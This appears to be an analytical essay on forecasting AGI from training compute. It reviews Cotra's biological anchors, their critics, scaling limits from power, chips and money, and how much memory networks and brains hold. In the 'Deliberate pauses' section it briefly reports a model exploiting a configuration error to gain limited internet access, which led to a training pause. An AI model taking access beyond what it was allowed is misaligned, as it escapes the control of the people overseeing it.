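In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated the compute needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would raise world economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent. This concept overlaps with AGI but is not the same. She made six estimates, called anchors, each based on a different biological quantity. All six assume the algorithms of 2020.

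Three of the anchors imagine a neural network about the size of a brain. She took $10^{15}$ FLOP a second for the brain and allowed ten times as much for a less efficient machine. Existing networks suggested that a model this large would have around $3\times10^{14}$ parameters. Its training compute is then

$$\text{training FLOP}=F\times H\times KP^{\alpha},$$

where $F$ is the compute for one second of human-speed thought, $P$ is the number of parameters, and $KP^\alpha$ is the number of training examples, from a fitted scaling law. $H$ is the "effective horizon length", roughly how many seconds of thought go by before anyone can tell whether the model did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately. A model that learns to run a company might wait a year, and every example would cost a year of computation.

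Cotra called $H$ her biggest source of uncertainty and tried medians of about half a minute, nine hours and one year. Each step makes the horizon about a thousand times longer and the median requirement about three thousand times larger. She couldn't say which was right, because training on short tasks might teach most of the useful concepts and leave little to learn from long ones, or the crucial ability might be learning new skills over months, which evolution selected for across whole lifetimes. In one of her calculations, the shortest tasks get a fixed share of the training data, the next shortest get the same share of the remainder, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80 percent and 4.4 years if it is 20 percent.

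The lifetime anchor starts from the computation that a brain does between birth and age 32. At $10^{15}$ FLOP a second for a billion seconds, this is $10^{24}$ FLOP. Cotra raised her median to $10^{27}$ FLOP, partly because machines learn much less efficiently than people. GPT-3 had trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the game StarCraft, had trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. She raised the median again, to $10^{28}$ FLOP, because companies could already have afforded the lowest amounts and had not produced anything transformative.

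Under the genome anchor, the brain-speed model still has a horizon of years but needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Cotra doubted that researchers could design so compact a model. She also calculated that a mouse-sized version should have cost about $2 million to train, yet nobody had built a system that learned new games as fast as a person does.

Her highest estimate counts the computation in every animal nervous system since the first neurons. She assumed $10^{21}$ creatures alive at any moment, each doing about as much computation as a nematode worm ($10^4$ FLOP a second), for $10^{16}$ seconds, which gives $10^{41}$ FLOP.

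We can compare these numbers with today's models by extrapolating from GPT-4, which took $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP to train. If the largest training runs have grown fourfold a year since its release in March 2023, they now take about $3\times10^{27}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, which fits that growth rate. If algorithms have also become three times more efficient each year, they are now about a thousand times more efficient than when Cotra wrote, and today's largest run would be equivalent to about $3\times10^{30}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

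| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude above 2026 | Time at the example's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation to age 32, adjusted upwards | $10^{28}$ | Already passed | – |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after half a minute | $10^{31}$ | 0.5 | 5 months |
| Genome | Genome-sized set of parameters, feedback after years | $3\times10^{33}$ | 3 | 2.5 years |
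| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after nine hours | $3\times10^{34}$ | 4 | 3.4 years |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after a year | $10^{38}$ | 7.5 | 6.4 years |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems | $10^{41}$ | 10.5 | 8.9 years |

*Requirements from Cotra. The last two columns extend recent trends and are not her forecasts.*

The requirements differ by a factor of ten trillion, but compute growing fifteenfold every year would cover that range in eleven years. Growth almost certainly won't stay that fast for that long, because reaching the evolution anchor this way would take more than a million times as much physical compute as today's largest training run.

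Forecasters still use Cotra's numbers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from Epoch AI, uses a central estimate of $10^{36.5}$ FLOP and a range of $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$. If that range is meant to cover 80 percent of the probability, $\sigma$ is about 3, as in the example.

The scaling law used in the three network anchors adds uncertainty, because Cotra applied it to models more than a thousand times larger than GPT-3. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) supports her assumption that the amount of training needed rises in proportion to the horizon, though its evidence comes from rather artificial environments. It also warns that her method is particularly sensitive to the exponent that links the best model size to compute. If the exponent is 0.5, a model a thousand times larger needs a million times as much compute. If it is 0.4, the model needs about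 30 million times as much.

### An estimate without biology

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, estimates the compute requirement from the scaling law for text rather than from the brain. A model that could write scientific papers indistinguishable from those of human scientists could presumably do much of a scientist's intellectual work, so the compute needed to train it is a rough upper limit on what AGI requires.

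The scaling law gives a way to calculate this. In the formula $L(C)=L_\infty+A\,C^{-\alpha}$, the error above the floor, $A\,C^{-\alpha}$, is also the average evidence per token that would tell a perfect judge the text came from the model and not from a person. (This holds if $L_\infty$ is the true unpredictability of human text.) The evidence adds up as the judge reads. After $k$ tokens, the odds that the judge has identified the model correctly reach nine to one when $k\,A\,C^{-\alpha}=\ln 9$. The compute needed to survive $k$ tokens of inspection is therefore

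$$R=\left(\frac{A\,k}{\ln 9}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

A fit that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 implies an $\alpha$ of about 0.15. At that value, a text ten times longer requires about five million times more compute. Human judges are far from perfect, so a model can fool them for longer. If they need fifty times as much text as a perfect judge, the compute requirement falls by about eleven orders of magnitude, almost as much as the spread of Cotra's anchors.

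A compute requirement based on a measured scaling law isn't much firmer than one based on biology, because the forecaster still has to judge how long a convincing text must be and how observant the reader is. The result is meant as an upper limit, so it doesn't rule out AGI with much less compute. For example, a model could be excellent at research and still write text that anyone could recognise as a machine's.

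### How the anchors have done

Cotra combined her anchors with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithms, and got a median date of 2052. By 2022 she had moved it to about 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander credits her with seeing that more compute would drive progress and with forecasting spending growth and falling chip prices fairly well. But she expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, and the later estimate was 200 percent. She had based her figure mostly on a study of image classifiers, then lowered it because she thought progress on a transformative model would be slower. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

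Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this explains why effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the roughly 3.6-fold her forecast implied. In 2020, the largest model was about twelve orders of magnitude below her central requirement. Closing that gap would take about 22 years if compute grew 3.6-fold every year, or about 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold.

The formula for $T$ shows why the growth rate $g$ mattered so much. If the requirement is $m$ orders of magnitude away, a small error $\delta$ in $g$ moves the date by about $m\delta/g^2$ years. With Cotra's numbers, an error of 0.1 in $g$ moved the date by almost four years, while a tenfold error in the requirement moved it by less than two. Critics in 2020 could reasonably have worried more about the growth forecast than about the requirement. The requirement matters more in the illustrative example for 2026 because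 the remaining distance is shorter. There, the same error in $g$ moves the date by three or four months, while a tenfold error in the requirement moves it by ten months.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two rough inputs, and pointed out that its forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident because it treated growth rates as fixed numbers. As Alexander notes, Cotra's report gave AGI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving by a date that is now a typical median forecast for its arrival.

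Alexander also reports that John Crox put newer figures into Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model and got a date of about 2030. The new growth rates alone moved the model's date only from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from cutting the requirement from $10^{36}$ to $2\times10^{32}$ FLOP, after a judgment that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research. Alexander takes the 2030 date as a sign that the method was sound and only an input was wrong, but the date depends partly on that judgment, which is no easier to check than the anchors were.

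So far, forecasters can check only the growth rate, because nobody will know $R$ until somebody builds AGI. An updated model's agreement with popular opinion about the date is weak evidence for the model's compute requirement, especially when popular opinion has influenced the inputs.

The horizon anchors have been partly tested. Cotra's horizon is the length of the tasks a model needs in training, whereas METR's time horizon measures the tasks a finished model can complete. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* confuses the two when it treats the short-horizon anchor as ruled out because models can already do tasks that take people hours and still aren't AGI. That anchor also hasn't failed yet, because its median is still slightly above today's effective compute. Today's models did most of their training on predicting the next token, where feedback is immediate, and they now complete some tasks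 that take a skilled person 16 hours. This suggests that skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, which favours the lower anchors. The evidence isn't conclusive, because laboratories have also used reinforcement learning on longer tasks.

### Do brains and machines use computation in the same way?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the comparison is worthless. In a 2021 dialogue, which Alexander reviewed in *Biological Anchors*, he argued that brains and computers use their resources so differently that the amount one needs is no useful guide to what the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted AGI for the year a computer could first draw 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find a different method before the 2050s that would make the calculation irrelevant.

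The example works because power consumption obviously isn't what makes brains intelligent. Computation is a more plausible explanation. If we rank animals and neural networks by the computation that went into their learning, the order looks roughly right, with worms at the bottom, then bees, cats and people, and with language models close to people. But comparing the intelligence of a cat with that of a program that plays Minecraft is mostly a matter of impression, so the ranking can't justify much confidence in a precise compute requirement.

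A better reply is that growth is so fast that an error of six orders of magnitude in the comparison would move the date by only about five years. The comparison would be useless only if its errors were larger than this. They could be, since a brain estimate enters Cotra's network anchors twice, in the size of the model and in the amount of data a model of that size needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), point out that all her anchors depend on the same simple count of synapses and signals. If the brain did a thousand times more computation than she thought, the requirements of the three network anchors would all rise by about six orders of magnitude, and averaging them wouldn't remove the error.

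David Schneider-Joseph found another weakness, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra judged how much less efficient machines are than brains by looking at comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so it isn't clear why the result should describe the algorithms of 2020. The base year matters because every update of her model multiplies compute by the algorithmic gains since 2020. If algorithms improve threefold a year, moving the base year by a decade changes the requirement by almost five orders of magnitude.

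Yudkowsky's prediction of a new method has had mixed results. Alexander thinks that no such shift has happened and that scaling laws have mostly held. But starting in 2024, laboratories got large gains by training models to reason at length before they answer. GPT-5 was far more capable than GPT-4, though it probably took only two or three times as much training compute. A forecast based on training compute alone would have badly underestimated that improvement. Forecasters can call reasoning a better algorithm and count it as effective compute, but if they do this with every surprise after the fact, the forecast becomes hard to test.

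### Enough compute may not be enough

The formula for $T$ gives the date when AGI becomes possible, but predicting AGI's arrival from that date requires another assumption. Jennifer Lin, in a prize-winning review of Cotra's report, doubts that the network designs of 2022 would scale to AGI. If they wouldn't, a bigger training run would produce a better language model that still lacked something AGI requires.

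The evolution anchor is supposed to answer this. Evolution produced intelligence without any insight into it, so a search with as much computation should succeed however little the researchers understand. Lin objects that nobody knows how to describe a set of possible designs that both contains AGI and can be searched efficiently by a computer. Evolution also tested its designs in an environment with other animals, weather and food, but Cotra's $10^{41}$ FLOP counts only the computation done by nervous systems. Even the highest anchor is therefore not a guaranteed upper limit.

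Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting rough limits on the date. Using it for the lower limit is reasonable, because an anchor can show that a requirement would be expensive. The upper limit is weaker because it needs the extra assumption that Lin disputes.

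Fast growth would give the assumption that compute is enough a fair test within a decade. Suppose somebody gives even odds that it is true. If it is, they accept the bell curve from the example, and if it isn't, they expect no AGI in the next several years. After seven years of fifteenfold growth, the bell curve leaves about a 9 percent chance that AGI still hasn't arrived. If it hasn't, their probability that compute is enough should fall from 50 percent to about 8 percent. Raising $R$ every year in response would avoid the test.

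A less extreme possibility is that compute is necessary and researchers then need time to find the right use for it. The arrival date is then $T$ plus the random wait from the previous section. A short wait barely widens the range of possible dates, but if the wait is likely to last decades, knowing $R$ exactly would hardly help predict the arrival date.

### The cost of running AGI

AGI in the sense used here must also cost no more than a human, which adds a second threshold. Moravec saw this in 1988. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain in 2010, but a $1,000 computer to do so only around 2030. The arrival date is when somebody can train AGI or when running it is cheap enough, whichever is later.

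Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat running cost as one of the hardest steps. They require a system that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for at most $25 an hour, and give a 16 percent chance that costs will fall that far by 2043 if the earlier steps succeed. They multiply this by nine other probabilities, including 60 percent for the necessary algorithms and 40 percent for fast enough training, to get a 0.4 percent chance that all ten steps succeed. Even if low running costs were certain, the other nine steps would keep the total at 2.5 percent.

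A critic objected that the steps overlap, since much better algorithms could make up for expensive chips. The two replied that each of their probabilities already assumes success at the earlier steps. Multiplying such probabilities is correct, but they are hard to estimate well. For example, if the training date and the cost date each have a 50 percent chance of falling before 2035 and are independent, there is a 25 percent chance that both do. If the same advances in chips and algorithms drive both dates, the chance can be close to 50 percent.

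There is also a reason to expect running costs to be the easier threshold. If a training run uses $R_p$ physical FLOP and costs $B$ dollars, then each FLOP costs $B/R_p$. A copy that needs $F$ FLOP a second costs

$$3600\,F\times\frac{B}{R_p}$$

dollars an hour. Imagine a run of $3\times10^{31}$ FLOP for $1 trillion, which would require compute to become dozens of times cheaper than it is now. A copy that needs Cotra's $10^{16}$ FLOP a second would then cost about $1.20 an hour. If it needs $10^{18}$, the cost is $120 an hour, and at $10^{21}$, the level that Carlsmith thought the brain was unlikely to exceed, it is $120,000.

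For AGI that takes an enormous run to train, then, the running cost is a serious obstacle only if each copy needs well over ten times the compute Cotra estimated. A copy could need that much if synapses do much more computation than Carlsmith thought, or if the system has to reason for hours about problems that a person solves in minutes. Running cost could also be an obstacle if AGI needs much less training than the anchors suggest, because a laboratory might then be able to train it while compute is still expensive. The first AGI could then remain a demonstration for years because it costs more to run than the people it is supposed to replace.

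## What a slowdown in compute growth does to the odds

In the example where AGI needs about four orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's largest training run, there was almost no chance of waiting more than ten years, but that result was based on effective compute growing fifteenfold every year. Chip production, power supply and the incomes of the companies funding AI grow much more slowly, so this growth has to slow too, unless AI itself removes the limits. 80,000 Hours concludes that the world will probably either reach AGI by around 2030 or see progress slow significantly, in which case the yearly chance of AGI would fall.

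### How the yearly chance falls

If AGI arrives as soon as a training run is large enough, the hazard rate is

$$h=g\times q.$$

Here $g$ is the growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude a year, and $q$ is the chance, per order of magnitude, that a little more compute is enough for AGI, given that all smaller amounts have failed. A slowdown lowers $g$, which depends mostly on factories and budgets, but doesn't change $q$, which depends on what the forecaster believes about AGI.

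The example put a bell curve on the requirement, centred four orders of magnitude above today's largest run, with a standard deviation of 3. After four years at 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, supply has grown by 4.72. Writing $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a standard bell curve below $z$, the share of possible requirements still out of reach is

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{4.72-4}{3}\right)=1-\Phi(0.24)\approx0.405.$$

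Suppose AGI hasn't arrived by then. If growth continues at the same rate for four more years, supply reaches 9.44 and the share out of reach falls from 0.405 to $1-\Phi(1.81)\approx0.035$. The chance of AGI during those four years is $1-0.035/0.405$, or about 91 percent. If growth falls to 0.3 a year, supply reaches 5.92, the share out of reach is $1-\Phi(0.64)\approx0.261$, and the chance is $1-0.261/0.405$, or about 36 percent.

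The yearly chance is 28 percent in year four. It would have risen to 35 percent in year five, but the slowdown cuts it to about 9 percent. After that it rises slowly to 11 percent in year eight.

A rate of 0.3 means that effective compute doubles each year. That is what happens if physical compute grows 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, and algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the drop is much smaller:

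| Physical compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Chance of AGI in years five to eight | Median wait after year four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 91% | 1.5 years |
| 1.5× | 3× | 67% | 2.7 years |
| 1.5× | 1.3× | 36% | 5.9 years |

*All rows assume that AGI has not arrived by the end of year four.*

The slowdown has a smaller effect on the odds measured from today than on these numbers, because more than half of the probability falls in the first four years. The chance of AGI within eight years is 96 percent with steady growth and 71 percent with the sharpest slowdown in the table. The chances are much lower for a forecaster who starts with only even odds that compute is enough. Four years without AGI would cut the odds that compute is enough to 31 percent, and the chance of AGI over the next four years would be 28 percent with continued growth and 11 percent without it.

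The calculation also treats the slowdown as unrelated to how far away AGI is. That is reasonable if limits on chip production cause the slowdown. But if investors stop paying because the models have disappointed them, the slowdown is evidence that AGI requires a lot of compute, and 36 percent is too high.

### Power, chips and money

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) is the most detailed public study of the limits on compute growth. It examines whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade, and estimates the largest training run that each of four limits would allow.

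| Limit | Estimate for 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts for one developer's network of US data centres | $2\times10^{28}$ to $2\times10^{30}$ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | $10^{29}$ to $5\times10^{30}$ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | $6\times10^{28}$ to $2\times10^{32}$ |
| Latency | Minimum time for each step of training | $3\times10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

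Latency limits training because a network has to update its parameters many times in sequence, and each update takes some minimum time however many chips share the work. The study estimated that a training run of about $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The study projected that power would run short first.

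The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. A run of $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. More efficient chips, less precise arithmetic and longer training should together cut the power needed per unit of compute about 24-fold, so the run would need roughly 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected US data centres to grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, with 60 going to uses other than AI. If one company gets a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and spends 80 percent of its share on training, it has 8 gigawatts, only about 2 more than the trend requires.

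Construction has kept up so far. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. In June 2026, Epoch expected no site to be much larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, until the second half of 2027. Two sites with the equivalent of about 3.5 million H100s each should then bring growth back to trend. One site of that size could do about $2.5\times10^{28}$ FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent of its top speed. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year from early 2028, a single site could do the $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP run by late 2029, so the 2024 estimate still looks reasonable.

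Sites of this size strain local grids. In 2024 the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that there were places that could support a 1-gigawatt data centre, but that a 5-gigawatt site would be hard to find. The latest US power stations above 3 gigawatts had taken about five years to build. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, AI chips were drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide by July 2026. 80,000 Hours expects them to use at least 4 percent of US electricity by 2028 at current sales, and another tenfold increase would take 40 percent. Still, electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. Power shortages therefore seem more likely to delay growth in compute than to stop it.

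Limits on chip supply are harder to overcome. AI has grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. AI chips already take about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them, so that share can double only once more. After that, growth would depend on new factories, which need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Drawing on remarks by the chip analyst Dylan Patel, 80,000 Hours says that ASML, even at full capacity, might support only 20 percent more chip production a year from 2029. With chips getting 30 percent more efficient each year, AI compute would grow by about 50 percent a year, which is the 1.5-fold rate in the example. This is one analyst's view of one supplier, and trillions of dollars in AI revenue would give the companies involved a strong incentive to expand production faster.

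Growth in the supply of AI computing power has already slowed from its peak. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown faster, about fivefold a year since 2020 by Epoch AI's estimate, partly because laboratories have used a rising share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of all AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, so they can keep increasing their share for a while. If their compute grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from a quarter to the whole supply in three years.

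The financial limit is already visible in company accounts. Epoch AI compared capital spending with cash from operations at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Since 2023, spending has grown about 70 percent a year and cash from operations 23 percent. If these trends continue, spending will exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending had already done so by June, while Microsoft's would not until 2028. But the companies remain profitable and can borrow or sell shares. Alphabet has raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

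Investors have not lost confidence yet, either. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. If spending kept growing 70 percent a year, it would reach about $6 trillion in 2030, roughly a twentieth of the world economy's current annual output. Nobody will spend that much without very large revenues from AI.

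### Who expects a slowdown, and when

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, expects funding to be the first limit on compute growth. He calculates that the compute of the leading training systems grows 3.55-fold a year, mostly because companies spend more. A system on this trend would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which he finds borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he finds implausible unless AI has become far more capable by then. Once spending stops rising, compute would grow only about 1.4-fold a year, as chips get cheaper. Training compute would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. Natural text would also run out at around the time spending stopped rising.

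A commenter on the essay thought 1.4-fold was too low, because factories would keep adding capacity even if spending stayed flat, and suggested 1.56-fold. At that rate the same increase would still be very slow, taking 17 years instead of 22. Another commenter pointed out that progress lags behind compute because laboratories need time to learn how to use what they have. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress might not look much slower until 2031 or 2032, which would keep the hazard rate high for a few years longer than the example assumes.

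Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) predicts a slowdown even if the money is available. A laboratory can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between deciding to build and having a product, so investors who want to see returns before committing more money must wait longer at each step. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster arrives in about 2035 instead of 2030.

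That forecast started from OpenAI's spending on compute growing 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI now puts OpenAI's growth at threefold and Anthropic's at fourfold, so longer lead times have not yet slowed the laboratories that matter most. Builders can also finish faster than usual, as xAI did when it completed the first Colossus cluster in 122 days.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, however, argues that exponential growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will likely continue until 2030. The disagreement is limited because most of the expected slowing comes in 2028 or later. As of September 2025, OpenAI also projected that its compute would grow at close to the old rate until about 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a gradual slowdown, and the philosopher Toby Ord has discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast reasons to doubt that AGI will arrive before 2030.

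A gradual slowdown weakens the "soon or much later" argument. 80,000 Hours very roughly gives a 40 percent chance of transformative AI in the next few years, 30 percent for a medium scenario that runs until 2036, and 30 percent for everything else. If "the next few years" means before 2030, the chance is about 15 percent a year until then and 11 percent a year from 2030 to 2035. That fall is much smaller than the drop from 28 to 9 percent in the example.

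### What slower compute would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to work out how much a slowdown would delay specific abilities. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. After a short adjustment period,

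$$\text{growth of horizon}=\gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)\times\text{growth of compute},$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage gain in horizon from 1 percent more training compute, and $\lambda/\beta$ is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 percent more experimental compute. Between 2018 and 2025 OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons both grew at roughly constant rates. The three infer that $\gamma$ is constant too, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. If researchers' labour also counts, and hiring continues as before, they estimate a 45 percent cut instead.

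Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models used nearly the same methods but very different amounts of compute. If the theory is right, a plot of horizon against compute should be a straight line on logarithmic scales, with a similar slope in both families. One shared slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, and 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its compute. Ten times more compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times longer. But the lines bent slightly downwards at the top and the test covered only two families, so they don't treat the result as decisive. They also inferred Qwen's horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them.

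They then put OpenAI's spending projection into the model. The projected arrival of AI that completes month-long tasks half the time moves from 2029 to 2033. If it has to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the downward bend is real, the delays grow a lot, and even week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability are delayed by seven years instead of two.

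The first of these forecasts already looks too slow. The leading models had passed 16 hours by September 2026, and a working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings more. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, models would reach month-long tasks in late 2027. At the older rate of seven months, they would reach them in 2028, about when OpenAI expected its compute growth to slow, so the slowdown would probably come too late to delay this milestone much. A slowdown is more likely to delay the 80 percent milestone, since today's models manage only about three hours at that reliability. They would reach a month in 2028 at four months per doubling, and in early 2030 at seven.

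The recent acceleration is also a problem for the theory. Horizon growth sped up by about three quarters, while frontier training compute stayed close to its long-run trend, so the two have not moved in proportion. 80,000 Hours attributes the acceleration to reinforcement learning, which went from a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 to a majority of it. That shift can't be repeated, so horizon growth may now fall back towards the growth of compute. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expects compute limits to slow horizon growth only somewhat, because companies would put more effort into algorithms. The model of Whitfill and colleagues leaves very little room for that extra effort to help, and it assumes that AI will not take over enough research to offset the slowdown.

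### Deliberate pauses

Developers can also choose to stop training, and trends in compute, storage and data don't predict when they will. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models in September 2026, after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October.

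Eleven days would hardly change the date of AGI's arrival, because effective compute grows by only about 9 percent in that time at the example's growth rate. A long pause by every laboratory would matter, but its effect would differ from that of a chip shortage, because factories could keep delivering chips while nobody trained on them. After a year's pause, the next training run could be several times larger than the last one. AGI would probably come later than without the pause, but the jump from one model to the next could be bigger.

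## Whether storage and memory set a threshold

A chip shortage limits memory as well as compute, and on the resource view AGI needs a minimum of both. "Storage" can mean the disks that hold training data, the parameters in which a model keeps what it has learned, or the fast memory attached to AI chips. A shortage of disks almost certainly won't delay AGI. Too few parameters could, but a laboratory would probably run short of compute first. Fast memory is already scarce, and the shortage could slow progress for years.

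Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens of text, or 60 terabytes at four bytes a token. Samsung plans to sell a 256-terabyte drive from early 2027, according to Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. Seven of these drives could hold 400 trillion tokens of text, which is Epoch AI's low estimate of the data available for a training run in 2030. Video takes far more space, but disks would still be a small part of the cost of a data centre with a million AI chips.

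### How much a network can hold

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts a network can store by training networks on invented biographies. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. Because the values are random, the information in them can be counted exactly. A birth date picked from 67,200 possibilities takes $\log_2 67{,}200\approx16$ bits, and a whole biography takes about 48, not counting the name. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote the biographies in English, trained networks of many sizes on them, and used each network's accuracy to calculate the minimum information it must have stored.

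The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter at every size, so one with 100 million parameters can hold roughly four million of these biographies. But to reach that capacity, they had to see each fact about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When seven of every eight training tokens were irrelevant text, the networks stored about 20 times less of the useful material. With a marker at the start of each useful passage, they stored about half as much as they would have without the irrelevant text.

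In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits a token and 704 bits a sequence. They then used each network's predictions to compress the sequences. If a sequence shrank from 704 bits to 100, the network must have held 604 bits of information about it. Networks with 100,000 to 20 million parameters memorised small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

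These numbers depend on the test. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter in a similar experiment with random labels. Applying the figure of 3.6 to a trillion-parameter model also means extrapolating 50,000-fold from the largest network used to measure it.

If the usual range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter holds for large models, they have plenty of room for facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could store more than the contents of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters. Companies have already released models of that size.

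More capacity doesn't always help. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, the networks memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, and only then started to learn general patterns. One explanation is that a network that can't store any more passages separately has to store what they have in common.

### What the brain holds

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that an adult remembers about a billion bits. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes one of Landauer's methods. Landauer used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and took a test minutes or days later. He compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, to allow for guessing, and divided the information retained by the time spent on the material. The result was about two bits a second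 for every kind of material. At 16 waking hours a day for 70 years, this comes to about 3 billion bits, or 370 megabytes. A network that stores 2 bits per parameter could hold that much in 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2 model.

Estimates based on the brain's physical structure are far higher. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) searched tissue from the rat hippocampus, which helps form memories, for places where one nerve fibre connected twice to the same branch of another cell. Both synapses in such a pair had received the same signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain adjusts them. Sizes typically varied by only about 8 percent within the 17 pairs, but 60-fold across the tissue. That range has room for about 26 distinguishable sizes, so a synapse's size could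 store about $\log_2 26\approx4.7$ bits.

If human synapses are similar and there are $10^{14}$ of them, we can compare the brain with a model that has a trillion parameters:

$$\text{model: }10^{12}\times3.6\text{ bits}\approx0.45\text{ TB},\qquad \text{brain: }10^{14}\times4.7\text{ bits}\approx59\text{ TB}.$$

The brain figure is 470,000 times Landauer's billion bits, mostly because the two studies measured different things. Landauer counted what people could show on a test. He credited someone who recognised a photograph with a few bits, though making sense of any photograph depends on years of visual learning. He also left out skills such as riding a bicycle. He acknowledged these limits in the title of his follow-up, Landauer (1988), *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

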